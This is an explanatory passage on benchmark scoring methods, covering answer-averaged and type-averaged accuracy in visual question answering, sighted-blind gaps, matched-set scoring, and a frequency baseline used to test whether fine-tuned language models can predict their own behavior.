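*An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* (Kafle and Kanan, 2017) proposed averaging over answers for its benchmark, TDIUC. The scorer calculates accuracy separately for the questions whose answer is "2", those whose answer is "3" and so on, and averages the results. Model B gets all the "2"s right and half the questions for each other answer, so it scores (100 + 50 + 50 + 50)/4 = 62.5%. A model that always gives the same answer scores at most 1/k, where k is the number of different answers. After correction for random guessing, the averaged scores equal the share of questions each model can solve.

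Some benchmarks also average scores over question types, so that common types don't dominate. On the first VQA benchmark, raising accuracy on "Is" and "Are" questions by 15% would add more than 5 points to the total, while answering every "Why" and "Where" question correctly would add only 4.1. TDIUC has 12 question types and reports both the ordinary mean of their scores and the harmonic mean, which drops further when a model does badly on some types. A model that scores 90% on one type and 30% on another has an ordinary mean of 60% and a harmonic mean of 45%.

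According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024), a model whose score falls a lot after averaging over answers probably does poorly on rare answers. But both kinds of averaging make the score depend heavily on small groups. In the counting example, one mistake on a question whose answer is "5" lowers the score by about three points instead of one. TDIUC has 521 questions about what objects are useful for, and they count as much as its 657,134 questions about whether an object is present. Averaging over answers also misses priors that depend on the object. If sofas usually come in twos and chairs in fours, a model could do well on both "2" and "4" from the question alone.

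### The gap and the matched set

The table's sighted-blind gaps rest on the assumption that each model guesses the same way without the picture as it does on questions it can't solve. Under that assumption, model B scores 55% blind and C scores 25%. The gap ranks the three models correctly, but it understates what B can do, because B can solve many questions by counting that it also guesses correctly when blind. Dividing the gap by the points the blind model missed, as in the correction for guessing, gives 22.5/45 = 50% for B and 45/75 = 60% for C.

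A large gap also doesn't rule out shortcuts that depend on the picture. A model that answers "tennis" whenever it sees a racket will do much worse without pictures, so its gap will be large even if it can't identify the sport a question is about.

With matched sets, a model earns credit only if it gets every question in a set right. The last row of the table assumes that each set pairs one question with two rooms containing different numbers of objects, and that every combination of numbers is equally common. Model A is right about at most one room in each pair, so it scores zero. Ma and colleagues' rotated 3D questions allow the same kind of check.

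Two benchmarks of questions about pictures use this rule. Each item in Winoground (2022) has two pictures and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, and the strictest score requires a model to match them all correctly. Each item in NaturalBench (2024) has two pictures and two questions. The answer to each question depends on the picture, so a model that ignores the pictures can't get the whole item right.

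Scoring by matched sets heavily penalizes models that have a skill but use it unreliably. Model C gets 70% of individual questions right but only 49% of pairs, and it would get 24% of sets of four if its mistakes were independent. The rule also doesn't stop a model from using a shortcut in the pictures. If one picture shows a tennis match and the other a ski slope, a model can get both right by spotting the racket and the skis. The designer has to find pictures that have different answers but are otherwise as similar as possible.

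Matching can also introduce its own predictable pattern. If the answers to a pair of yes/no questions always differ, a model that receives both pictures together only has to decide which is more likely to be a "yes". Evaluators can prevent this by giving the model one picture at a time.

### Predicting one's own most common behavior

The frequency baseline is also useful when a benchmark has no fixed answers. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models to predict their own behavior. They gave a model a prompt and asked, for example, what the second character of its response would be, or whether it would reply with an even number. They then ran the prompt separately to check the model's actual response.

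A model could do well here without using any information about how it would respond to a particular prompt. If it gives even numbers 80% of the time, it can be right 80% of the time by always predicting "even". The researchers therefore compared each model with a rule that always predicts the most common behavior for that type of question, and counted the model as failing if it didn't beat this rule.

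Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as the rule. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples, its average accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The trained model beat the rule on some kinds of question but not on others, such as predicting the third word of its response. Without this comparison, readers could have mistaken the 17-point gain for self-knowledge on every kind of question.

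As a second control, Binder and colleagues trained a different model on the same facts about the first one. If fine-tuning taught only which behaviors were common, the second model should have learned this equally well. But after this training, GPT-4o predicted Llama 3.1 70B's behavior 17 points less accurately than Llama did. Llama might still have been better at predicting which of its behaviors would be common on the new datasets, so this control doesn't replace the frequency baseline.

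In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model further to change its behavior, without training it on any new predictions about itself. Its predictions moved toward the new behavior. A model that had only memorized how often it used to do each thing would have kept predicting the old behavior.
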